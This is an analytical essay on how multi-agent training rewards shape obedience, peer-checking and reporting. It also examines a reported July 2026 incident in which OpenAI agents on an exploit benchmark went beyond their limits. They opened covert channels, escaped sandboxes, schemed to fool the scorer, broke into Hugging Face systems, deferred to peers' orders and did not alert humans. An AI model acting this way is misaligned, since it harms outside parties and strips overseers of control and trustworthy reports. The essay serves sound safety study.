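WideSeek-R1, for example, trains the same model to give such assignments and to carry them out. Xu and colleagues began with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and trained it to fill tables with information about many items, such as every national park in a country. The orchestrator can only start subagents and answer, so it must delegate all research. It can start up to ten subagents at a time, each with a search tool and a tool that summarises web pages. When they have all finished, it receives their final reports and decides whether to start more.

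The reward depends mostly on how well the final table matches the correct one, with small bonuses for using the right format and for opening at least one page, and a penalty for excessive length. Xu and colleagues then give every agent and every token in the run the same advantage, partly because more elaborate credit schemes might create new ways to game the reward.

Each subagent starts with standing instructions, followed by the orchestrator's assignment. The standing instructions tell it to complete the assignment while also considering the main task, but its context does not include the user's original request unless the orchestrator copies it into the assignment. The subagent therefore often cannot judge whether the assignment is a sensible part of the main task. If the assignment is to find the opening year of the second bridge, the subagent's best course is generally to find that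 year.

The shared outcome reward doesn't directly reward obedience. A subagent would receive a positive advantage if it ignored a bad assignment and found something that made the final answer correct, and a negative one if it carried out an assignment that led the team to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot distinguish poor orchestration from a subagent's mistake. But following assignments will tend to be rewarded as long as the orchestrator is competent and knows more about the whole task than the subagent does.

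A model trained to follow an orchestrator's instructions might learn to obey the orchestrator, to complete whatever assignment it starts with, or to obey any message that appears to direct the work. If every instruction in training comes from a legitimate orchestrator and arrives at the start, all three rules lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so more training of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

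This changes only if some training runs contain an instruction the agent should ignore. Suppose that one run in fifty includes a message from an impostor asking a searcher to look up the wrong bridge, and that obeying it always makes the team miss a question it would otherwise have got right. An agent that obeys every message would then score 0.02 less on average than one that obeys only its orchestrator, whereas the two would score the same without such runs.

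WideSeek-R1's training environment probably contained very few of these cases. To save money, Xu and colleagues used an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2018 instead of the live web, so the subagents would rarely have met a page written to redirect them. Adding hostile pages would teach subagents not to obey instructions found in search results, but not necessarily to reject an unauthorised instruction from a peer that arrived through the same channel as the orchestrator's messages.

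Multi-agent training may not teach broad obedience. Language models normally go through other training before they learn to work in groups, and that training may teach them to give a user's instructions more authority than text returned by a tool. WideSeek-R1 could strengthen this distinction because it puts the assignment where a user's request would normally go. An agent that has learned to complete the task it was started with would ignore a peer's message it later found on a shared drive. Training in which agents exchange messages throughout a task, as OpenAI's collaboration tool allows, gives them more practice at adjusting their work in response to another agent.

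Obedience also depends on how much of the score comes from the subagent's own assignment. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* describes a method called M-GRPO, which gives each subagent a combined reward:

subagent's reward = 0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × correct final answer + 0.5 × quality of its own work

Another language model judges the quality of the subagent's work. A subagent gets 0.6 for an excellent report if the main agent fails, and 0.5 for a useless report if the main agent succeeds. An invalid format earns zero. According to *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, putting too much weight on the final answer would make the signal noisy, while putting too much on the quality of the subagent's own work would encourage work that didn't contribute to that answer.

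This reward encourages subagents to follow their assignments closely. Suppose the orchestrator assigns a subagent the wrong bridge to research. The subagent can earn 0.6 by researching that bridge perfectly, even though the team fails. If it saves the team by researching the right bridge instead, it earns only 0.5 when the judge gives no credit for work outside the assignment. Instructing the judge to credit such work could reverse this result.

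M-GRPO also limits self-sacrifice by subagents. A subagent that gave up all credit for its own work would lose 0.5 in reward and gain at most 0.4, even if it turned the team's certain failure into certain success. Smaller sacrifices could still raise its reward. Giving up a tenth of its quality score would lose it 0.05, and it would come out ahead if this raised the team's chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points. The group reward in the five-agent example is therefore much more likely to produce complete self-sacrifice than this form of subagent training.

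### Delegating to frozen subagents

Training reinforces delegation when runs with subagents score better than runs without them. Bonuses, such as the temporary ones Kimi Team used, can add to this pressure, but rewarding only the final result can be enough. WideSeek-R1 gave no bonus for starting subagents, yet the average number per task rose from 7.2 in the untrained system to 14.1 after training.

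Joint training can also favour large teams by accident. If every agent's update counts equally, a successful run with an orchestrator and ten subagents contributes eleven updates, while a successful run with an orchestrator and one subagent contributes two. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues average over the agents in each run, so that both teams have the same total influence. The orchestrator's decisions then make up one eleventh of the large team's update and half of the small team's. Delegation still doubled, which suggests that extra subagents were improving the results, or at least that the orchestrator had learned to associate them with better results.

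Training teaches a narrower range of behaviour when the subagents are frozen. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) starts a supervisor and its subagents from the same model. In its main multi-agent experiments, only the supervisor is updated, and each subagent works from a prompt specific to its role. Whether a subagent obeys, questions or ignores an instruction does not directly change the model.

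A supervisor trained this way practises giving instructions and never receives any from a superior agent. The reward should make it better at dividing work, wording assignments and choosing which reports to use. It might also learn to act on recommendations in those reports, such as a subagent's suggestion to search another archive. This could teach it to follow peers, though less strongly than training a subagent to carry out assignments would.

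The clearest prediction is therefore that orchestration training produces an agent that tries to direct others. Among peers, it would be more likely to propose a division of labour than to accept one proposed by another agent. A model trained both to direct other agents and to work under direction, like WideSeek-R1, could do either.

Training both roles can improve performance. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, training the main agent and the subagent together gave consistently better results than freezing the subagent on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. Xu and colleagues also found that their trained model did best when it filled both roles. Developers who follow these results will train more agents to carry out other agents' assignments, so it will matter more whom those agents learn to obey.

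### Playing against an opponent

In zero-sum self-play, whatever one player gains, the other loses. An action that raises the opponent's chance of winning by 0.1 lowers the player's own by 0.1, so the reward discourages helping. This is true even though the opponent is a copy with the same weights, because the method scores each player's actions only by that player's result.

This reward encourages a player to predict what its opponent knows and will do. In the competitive bridge game, if half the dates are false, a player that accepts every date judges correctly only half the time. A player that can check the dates judges correctly almost every time, so training reinforces checking. The copy that submits dates then has an incentive to invent false ones that are harder to detect.

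Obeying an opponent or adopting its goal would usually be a mistake in a competitive game. A player might follow an opponent's suggestion if it was useful, but the reward would train the player to judge the suggestion by its own interests. Cooperative training teaches nearly the opposite, even though both kinds of training may involve copies of the same model exchanging messages.

Self-play between teams can reward both cooperation and competition. In OpenAI Five, OpenAI subtracted each team's average reward from the rewards of the opposing players, so that all ten players' rewards added up to zero. Players therefore lost reward when the other team gained it, while a setting called "team spirit" rewarded them for helping their own team. Whether self-play makes a model more cooperative depends on which copies share a reward and whether the model can tell those copies from the others.

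### Checking claims and reporting misconduct

A reward encourages an agent to check a peer's claim when acting on unchecked claims would lose more points, on average, than checking them. Suppose acting on a false date loses one point and checking a date loses 0.05. If one date in five is wrong, a reliable check saves a net 0.15 points on average. If only one in fifty is wrong, checking loses a net 0.03, so training discourages it.

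Cooperative training may therefore produce agents that trust their peers too readily. Under a group reward, a peer has no incentive to deceive its teammates, and false claims become rarer as the agents improve, so checking them is useful less often. This trust would be reasonable in the training environment but dangerous with peers that were hostile or had made the same mistake. Free-riding adds to the problem, because an agent that checks nothing gets the same team score as one that does all the checking.

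Shared outcome rewards create a similar difficulty, because a subagent that gives a false report is still rewarded when the team succeeds. When the final answer is in a valid format, Xu and colleagues remove subagent runs that exceed the limits on length or number of turns from the training data. This prevents visibly failed subagents from getting credit for the team's success, but a subagent that finishes within the limits and gives a plausible but false report still gets credit.

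Orchestrators have a stronger reason to check, because they combine reports that may conflict. With the untrained Qwen3-4B, performance began to fall at ten parallel subagents, and Xu and colleagues suggest that conflicting reports overwhelmed the orchestrator. The trained system kept improving up to ten. This suggests that training can help a team deal with conflicting information, although the subagents had also learned to write better reports, so the improvement does not come from checking alone.

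Zhang describes the opposite failure, in which an orchestrator copies a subagent's summary into its own work and appears to make progress without learning anything new. Rewarding the final answer discourages this only if the copied errors affect that answer often enough. Training with frozen subagents has the same limitation. If they are unusually reliable on the training tasks, the orchestrator gets little practice in doubting them.

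Reporting a peer to a human is harder to learn from any of these designs, because the rewards in WideSeek-R1, M-GRPO and Kimi's PARL contain no term for it. A report could still affect the final score indirectly, but only if agents had someone to report to and the report changed what happened next.

Group rewards could discourage agents from reporting a peer's cheating. For example, one of five agents might find the answer key and share it, raising the team's total from an expected 1.5 to 5. If reporting the peer ends the run and gives everyone zero, each agent loses by reporting. An individual reward has the same effect on an agent that is using the stolen answers. In a zero-sum game, reporting an opponent would increase an agent's reward if a referee penalised cheating. The published descriptions of cooperative systems include no comparable referee.

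A developer who wanted agents to report misconduct would therefore need to reward reporting separately, or rely on other training strong enough to outweigh the loss. The reward would also have to depend on whether the accusation was true. Otherwise agents could earn it by accusing their peers, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

### Deciding when to stop

An agent may stop because further work is no longer worth the effort, or because it has reached the limit of what it is allowed to do. These are separate decisions, and a reward for a correct final answer does very little to train either.

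Suppose an orchestrator's current answer has a 0.70 chance of being right and another round of subagents would raise this to 0.75. If the reward depends only on the final answer, continuing is better. If the reward also deducts 0.10 for the extra round, stopping is better. Zhang proposes training orchestrators on this kind of comparison. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no explicit training method for stopping. In the systems Zhang surveyed, an outside check on the answer or a fixed step limit ended the run.

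Some methods train stopping indirectly. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* lists "stop" as one of the actions an agent can choose, alongside using a tool and delegating. Because that choice affects the final reward, training can change it, even though the reward has no term for stopping at the right time.

In WideSeek-R1, where more work improved the answer and carried little penalty, agents took more turns after training. The orchestrator averaged 3.8 turns per task, up from 2.3, and the whole team averaged 91, up from about 23. Some of the extra turns were useful, because results also improved. The increase still fits the prediction that a reward focused on the final answer will teach agents to continue for longer.

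A group reward adds a reason for an agent to keep working after it finishes its own task, because stopping lowers the group's expected reward as long as the agent can still help a peer. An agent that keeps helping its peers after finishing its own task would therefore be better evidence of group-reward training than one that just works for a long time.

These reward calculations don't teach an agent to stop when a human tells it to or when it discovers that a task requires forbidden actions. If stopping gives zero and continuing might give one, the reward favours continuing in both cases. Zhang also found no paper with an explicit training objective for responding to human intervention during a run. The graders that OpenAI announced in August 2026 reward stopping safely when a task is broken, but OpenAI did not describe a reward for recognising when a team has done enough.

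### Predictions for each design

The table shows how each reward affects each behaviour when the developer doesn't reward that behaviour separately. The individual and group columns cover peers that each produce their own answer. The shared outcome column covers subagents, and the frozen-subagent column covers the orchestrator that directs them.

| Behaviour | Individual reward | Group reward | Shared outcome reward | Frozen subagents | Zero-sum self-play |
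|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating | Reinforces it if others' work raises the agent's own score | Reinforces it if it raises the team total | Leaves it untouched, unless subagents can delegate or share weights with a trained orchestrator | Reinforces it if subagents improve the final answer | Leaves it untouched |
| Following a peer's instructions | Reinforces it only if it raises the agent's own score | Reinforces it if it raises the team total | Reinforces following the orchestrator, but may not separate this from following any agent | Mostly leaves it untouched | Discourages it |
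| Adopting a peer's goal | Discourages it if the agent's own task suffers | Reinforces it if the peer gains more than the agent loses | Gives practice in taking aims from another agent, but leaves replacing the assigned task untouched | Leaves it untouched | Discourages it |
| Helping a peer at one's own cost | Discourages it, apart from exchanges that repay the cost | Reinforces it if the team total rises and the method compares teams | Mostly leaves it untouched, since subagents have no separate answer to give up | Leaves it untouched | Discourages it |
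| Seeking contact with other agents | Reinforces it if agents find useful peers | Reinforces it if contact helps any member of the team | Leaves it untouched when subagents are isolated | Leaves it untouched when the harness supplies the subagents | Leaves it untouched |
| Checking a peer's claims | Reinforces it if errors cost more than checks | Reinforces it if errors are common, but allows free-riding | Gives a weak signal, because false reports share in the team's success | Reinforces it if subagents' errors often spoil the answer | Reinforces it |
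| Reporting a peer to humans | Leaves it untouched, or discourages it if the agent benefits from the misconduct | Leaves it untouched, or discourages it if the team benefits | Leaves it untouched, or discourages it if the report lowers the final score | Leaves it untouched, or discourages it if the report lowers the final score | Leaves it untouched without a referee |
| Stopping | Reinforces it after the agent's own task if extra steps carry a cost | Discourages it while the agent can still help others | Discourages it while more work improves the final answer at little cost | Discourages it while more work improves the final answer at little cost | Leaves it untouched if the rules end the game |

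## What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no tool for contacting the others. Some of them still found one another and shared their work on an improvised message board. They also left their sandboxes, tried to deceive the program they expected to score them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

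*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1 and the investigators call HPIM. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

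### Isolated agents with impossible tasks

Each ExploitGym task names one flaw in a program, and the instructions told agents that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. In many tasks, the named flaw cannot lead to the flag. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30–40% of the target programs.

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may be very hard rather than impossible, but the gap strongly suggests that agents turned to the board when they were not making progress on their own.

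The agents that drove the incident also used an unusual amount of reasoning effort, and many ran for days. About 1,200 agents used the board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. Since they mostly had hopeless tasks and plenty of time, they are a poor guide to what a typical agent would have done. OpenAI also ran them without the system prompt and safeguards of its public products. In a later test, adding that prompt and those safeguards made attacks of this kind far rarer.

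### How the agents found each other

Agents had left messages for one another before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on an internal service that supplies software packages, asking for a missing file it needed. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. According to OpenAI, IM1 was in training while this earlier message board existed. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service in early July, but that did not undo anything the model had learned by then.

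On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had been searching the package service for anything useful, noticed that other agents were using it too, and left a message asking for ideas. The agent, which founded the main board, wanted help with its own task, so an individual reward would explain its first message as well as a group reward would. It did not know that another group of agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier.

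Six hours after the founder's first message, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their opening words. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 of them, asked for something in 19,000, and openly coordinated work in only about 3,800, for example by claiming a task or calling a halt. The last figure is an undercount because some assignments opened like ordinary replies, but most of the traffic was an exchange of information.

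According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents took four hours to find a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got the answer and reject it. The agents therefore soon shared the goal of finding a general way to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

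This mistake changes how to interpret nearly everything that followed. A general method would have helped every agent on the board, including the one that found it, so agents could work for the group and for themselves at the same time. Many also believed that merely seeing the answer had disqualified them, which they called being "poisoned", and so thought they had little to lose.

### How they divided the work

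About ten hours after the founder's first message, a second agent with the same task found the board. It called itself PHASEONE[big]. The brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI had the investigators remove. The new agent had a much larger budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research.

The successor wrote in its chain of thought that it should delegate instead of owning everything, then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from near 20% to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took on more. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was so small, the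 true proportion could be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two.

The successor acted as an orchestrator and other peers acted as its subagents, although nobody had given it any authority over them. Some of them became recruiters, who looked for agents willing to run risky experiments. During the attack on Hugging Face, the successor played a smaller part, and other agents directed the work and assigned peers to "lanes".

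The agents also developed rules for shared resources. A resource could have an owner, and any agent could post a HOLD to pause work or a VETO to block a plan. These rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate waited, announced a countdown for objections, and then took over. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none answered. OpenAI also quotes an agent complaining that a peer had ignored requests to pause.

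Most of the agents on both sides of these arrangements were instances of IM1, so the same model readily gave assignments and accepted them. Training an orchestrator with frozen subagents would explain giving assignments more easily than accepting them. But ordinary training in following instructions could also explain why the agents accepted work from a peer.

### Why agents joined the attack

The attack grew out of the agents' search for information about the scorer. Some looked to Hugging Face for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, or even part of the scoring system itself. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others soon stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board joined quickly.

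Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
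| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

Each agent gave between three and four reasons on average. The most common reasons concerned passing the test, and the same analysis classed learning about the scorer as the main motive of about 60 agents. About a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. On these figures, most agents did not join simply because a peer told them to or because they wanted to help. The figures can't separate self-interest from cooperation any further, because information about the scorer would have served both. The investigators also had no time to check the classifications in detail.

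The agents often recognised that they were doing something OpenAI had not intended. In the transcripts they examined for this, the investigators found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only the second of these two reasons involves other agents.

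### Deference and goal adoption

OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote that it should not do real harm to outside infrastructure and that its instructions covered only the assigned target, then paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

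This is a clear case of deference because the message gave the agent no new information about whether the action was allowed. The agent had correctly worked out what its instructions covered, then let a peer with no authority override them. A subagent that had learned to obey any message that appears to direct the work, not only messages from its own orchestrator, would behave this way. However, OpenAI chose the example and does not say how often agents reversed themselves this way.

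It is harder to establish whether the agents adopted the group's goals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about how to finish their own task and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group, such as access and credentials. One agent knew that it had moved away from its assignment and described its new work as the swarm's: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

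Even so, the remark doesn't show that the agent had given up its original goal. An agent with an impossible task might work for the group because a general method is its own best chance of passing. Stronger evidence would be an agent that left its own solvable task unfinished to work on another agent's. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues point to such a case, and few agents with solvable tasks used the board.

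### Helping at a cost, and after finishing

Some experiments on the board required an agent to risk its own result. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had already disqualified itself and that what it learned could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but fairness and the value to the others favoured going ahead. It concluded: "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice."

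Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that KAM1196A carried out the experiment, but other agents did run theirs. One agent with little budget left volunteered for a test that a peer had warned could end its run, and its transcript stops immediately afterwards.

KAM1196A weighed its own loss against the total gain, which resembles the reasoning a group reward would teach. But it also believed that it was already unlikely to pass, so even a small weight on other agents' results could have made helping seem worthwhile. It actually had a lot to lose, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the answer that KAM1196A thought had disqualified it. The agent's belief matters more than what it actually stood to lose when judging what the model had learned, so the case is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than it first appears.

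Help from agents that had finished their own work avoids part of this problem, because they could expect nothing in return. The system shut agents down once they submitted an answer, so none could stay on the board to help, but several arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped running. One reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that it would never see the result but that leaving it for its peers would be altruistic. These arrangements also carried some risk, since a malfunction could have interrupted the scoring of the agent's own answer.

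An agent rewarded only for its own result has no reason to do this, even if its task was solvable and its answer correct. This behavior is therefore the best evidence in the incident that agents valued their peers' success for its own sake, or at least habitually acted as if they did.

Agents often gave help that took less effort. In most cases they shared what they found without any clear benefit to their own task. Wijk and colleagues saw a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for the same, but these were a very small part of the traffic. They also noticed no free-riding, such as an agent persuading others to do the general work while it concentrated on its own task. More trading and free-riding would be expected under an individual reward. However, posting a finding takes an agent very little effort, and an agent that quietly did less than its share would be hard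 to spot in such a large record.

### Agents that refused

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." A few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Such refusals were rare. Fewer than about 55 of the 533 established users of the board did not join the attack quickly, and some of those may have had reasons other than ethics. The roughly 500 board users who never joined can't all be counted as refusing, because many had stopped running before the attack began.

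Objections to particular tactics could succeed even though objections to the whole attack failed. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The first agent complied, which shows that deferring to peers could restrain an agent as well as embolden it. The vetoing agent was apparently the same one that had given the group Hugging Face credentials the day before the attack took off, so it objected to deceiving a person but not to using someone else's account.

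Other agents put their own score first. Agent 49903 had proposed the scheme for sending scoring information to the board, and several agents adopted it. Wijk and colleagues report that, as its own deadline approached, 49903 estimated that its planned experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its result and would help only in an unlikely case. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting. Unlike many of the agents that agreed to sacrifice themselves, it did not believe its chances were already gone. The contrast suggests that agents gave some weight to both their own results and their peers', and that the balance depended on what they thought they could lose.

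### Whether agents alerted humans

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. They found that between three and six of about 1,300 agents considered it and none tried.

The agents gave several reasons for not reporting. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another saw no user it could notify, and agents that made similar remarks did not look for another way to report. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority. For example, an agent that found a private key in some logs asked the board for urgent containment.

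This near-total silence is weak evidence of which kind of training the models had, since neither the published multi-agent rewards nor an ordinary reward for solving a task encourages reporting. The evaluation also gave agents no obvious person to tell. The agents that raised the matter on the board provide better evidence, because they saw a need to tell someone and chose other agents.

### What the investigators could not establish

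The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. They caught several errors and expect that others remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that it therefore described the agents' reasoning too charitably and made their coordination look more impressive than it was. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable because they rest partly on simple text searches. The counts of motives and many of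 the individual stories depend much more on the analysis agents' judgement.

The records were nearly complete. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. But many transcripts were missing short stretches, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them. Also, the reasons a model writes in its chain of thought may not be what caused its behaviour.

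OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' account before publication, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used IM1. OpenAI also drew on the investigation for its own report, so agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent confirmation. The investigators did not check OpenAI's claims.

Wijk and colleagues also could not run experiments on IM1, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so they could not test whether it would still defer to a peer if its task were solvable, or still make sacrifices if it believed it could pass. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not follow up one researcher's suggestion that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated messages on the board as instructions. Their findings therefore neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's view that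 the unauthorised communication came from multi-agent training, or its claim that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating.

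## The view that multi-agent training caused it

In its August 2026 blog post, OpenAI reports "rare cases" in which agents without multi-agent tools found side channels during training and used them to collaborate. It believes that this behaviour "started due to generalization from multi-agent training". This explains only how its agents came to communicate without permission, and OpenAI does not claim that multi-agent training caused the whole of the July incident.

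The post names four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI links only the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training. It observes that agents did not consistently distrust the goals their peers passed on, but does not explain why.

Even this limited claim would explain a lot if it is right, because without a shared channel the agents could not have pooled their discoveries or recruited one another for the attack.

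### Accounts that go further

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, adds that training then reinforced the use of the improvised channels, and that this probably made it easier for agents to think of using the package service as a message board in July. On this account, agents got the idea from multi-agent training, and later rewards on other tasks strengthened it.

The technical report also describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goals. It does not include multi-agent training among these factors, and OpenAI again names nothing in training as the cause of goal adoption.

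Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes a much stronger claim in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training, meaning training agents to work under an orchestrator, played an important role in making agents defer to one another. OpenAI does not make this claim where it discusses the agents' behaviour in its two August documents. Anderson published on the same day and discusses an earlier OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, which may be the source of the claim. For now, it is safer to treat the claim as Anderson's account of OpenAI's view. The closest support is one researcher's suggestion to Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain the agents' deference.

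### How side channels began during training

OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began by accident. An agent would leave a note or file on a shared system, usually as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Another agent would find it and infer that others were present and that the system could carry messages. OpenAI illustrates this with an invented but representative message in which an agent writes that the answer to question 12 is 42 and that it needs the answer to question 19.

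The note an agent left on the package service on 12 May was more deliberate. The agent reasoned that another agent in a different environment might have the file it needed, although its chain of thought suggests it did not expect an answer. The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file.

Multi-agent training could have contributed to both kinds of beginning, by making an agent more likely to think of asking others or to see a stray file as a chance to collaborate. Neither requires such training, since a model could also have learned from human writing that people leave notes for one another in shared places.

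Once agents had begun to exchange answers, an individual reward would have been enough to strengthen the habit. Suppose the agent in OpenAI's example receives the answer to question 19 and scores 1 instead of 0. If training credits the whole attempt, as GRPO does, it reinforces both the agent's request and its decision to post the answer to question 12. Multi-agent training is therefore necessary to OpenAI's explanation only to account for how the behaviour started, which is the part with the least direct evidence.

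### What the rising rate can show

OpenAI used AI monitors to search the agents' chains of thought from one of the training runs that contributed to IM1. According to the technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The text of the blog post mentions only the rise.

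In a hypothetical example, there might be 20 cases of unauthorised communication in every 10,000 attempts throughout the run, with the number of serious cases among them rising from 1 at the start to 8 at the end. Serious cases would have increased eightfold but would still be very rare. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an expanded scale, so the steepness of the curve is little guide to how common they became.

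The rise is good evidence that training failed to suppress serious communication, and it fits OpenAI's statement that training reinforced this behaviour. But the rise is weak evidence about where the behaviour came from, because training tends to make anything that raises the score more common, whatever its origin.

The rise may not come entirely from changes in the model. Agents in training left notes on the package service from May onwards, so later agents may have had more notes to find. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to IM1. An agent that searches more will find more shared systems, even if its interest in other agents has not changed. Running early and late versions of the model in identical, empty environments would remove the effect of accumulated notes, but not the effect of increased searching.

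The flat overall rate is compatible with OpenAI's explanation if the model was already disposed to seek partners before the run began. The rate could then stay flat while the content of the messages became more serious. If the disposition had grown during the run, communication of every kind should have increased. Testing the explanation would require a similar model trained without the collaboration tool. OpenAI says that improvised channels appeared while it was training "some" of its models, but it doesn't report how often they appeared in models with and without multi-agent training.

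### The group-reward hypothesis

OpenAI's claim is about communication and doesn't explain why an agent would risk its own result for others. Some commentators have proposed that OpenAI trained its agents on a group reward. The essay *Liquid Intelligence* (2026), which doubts this explanation, mentions speculation about it on the forum LessWrong. The most developed version of the hypothesis is that several agents worked on the same or different tasks, could communicate, submitted separate answers and received the sum of their scores.

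Proponents compare this with kin selection, the process by which a gene for self-sacrifice can spread. If an animal dies to save four relatives, each with a 50% chance of carrying the same gene, on average one copy of the gene is lost and two are saved, so the gene becomes more common. The gene corresponds to a disposition stored in the model's weights, and the relatives correspond to other copies of the model. Training on the summed score would strengthen a disposition to self-sacrifice whenever the others gain more than the helper loses.

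The comparison is useful but can mislead, because sharing weights does not have the same effect as sharing genes. Evolution favours a gene if more copies of it survive, whichever animals carry them, but rewarding each copy of a model individually discourages it from making sacrifices for the others, even if they are identical. The incentive to help therefore has to come from the group reward rather than the shared weights. Because every member of a team receives the same score, training is in some ways closer to selection between competing groups.

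The hypothesis could also explain why the agents were excited to find one another. Wijk and colleagues quote one that wrote, "We've found other agents!" If training had taught the model that hard tasks become easier with partners, agents stuck on hopeless tasks would have good reason to look for them and react strongly on finding them. But the excitement is weak evidence of a group reward, because an agent that cared only about its own score would also welcome help. The agents reacted just as strongly to other useful discoveries, such as a set of working Hugging Face credentials that one called a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!"

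Help from agents that had little to gain is better evidence. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent called V8SAME that extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed on the board that it matched the flag other agents had worked out by reverse-engineering. A group reward would explain this better than an individual one. But the message would have taken little effort, so it is stronger evidence that V8SAME was willing to help than that it was willing to make sacrifices.

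ExploitGym scored each agent separately, so sacrifice would not have raised an agent's score there. Proponents answer that a trained model can repeat what worked in training even when the same reward no longer applies. They also point to OpenAI's earlier work on games. Besides the Dota 2 system, OpenAI trained hide-and-seek agents with a team reward that hiders earned only if all of them stayed hidden. This work shows that OpenAI knows the method, but not that it used the method on IM1. Proponents also cite Anthropic's experiments, where agents cooperated less smoothly, as a sign that general ability is not enough for good cooperation.

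### The instruction-following hypothesis

Another proposal doesn't involve a group reward. OpenAI might have trained subagents on the orchestrator's result, as in WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO. These subagents could have learned to follow instructions they found in their environment, and would then have followed instructions on the message board even when this put their own scores at risk.

A subagent often does not need to understand how its assignment serves the larger task, because the orchestrator already keeps track of the goal. Working out the connection also takes effort, so training that rewards good results from short runs would tend to favour subagents that follow their instructions instead of pursuing the rewarded goal themselves.

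Proponents compare these agents to ants. An ant follows chemical trails that other ants have left, which usually lead it to work that benefits the colony, without working out what would help its queen reproduce. Biologists call this coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy. Parasites can exploit it, as some beetles do by imitating the colony's signals. Similarly, an agent that had learned to act on any message directing the work could serve a peer's goal as readily as its developer's.

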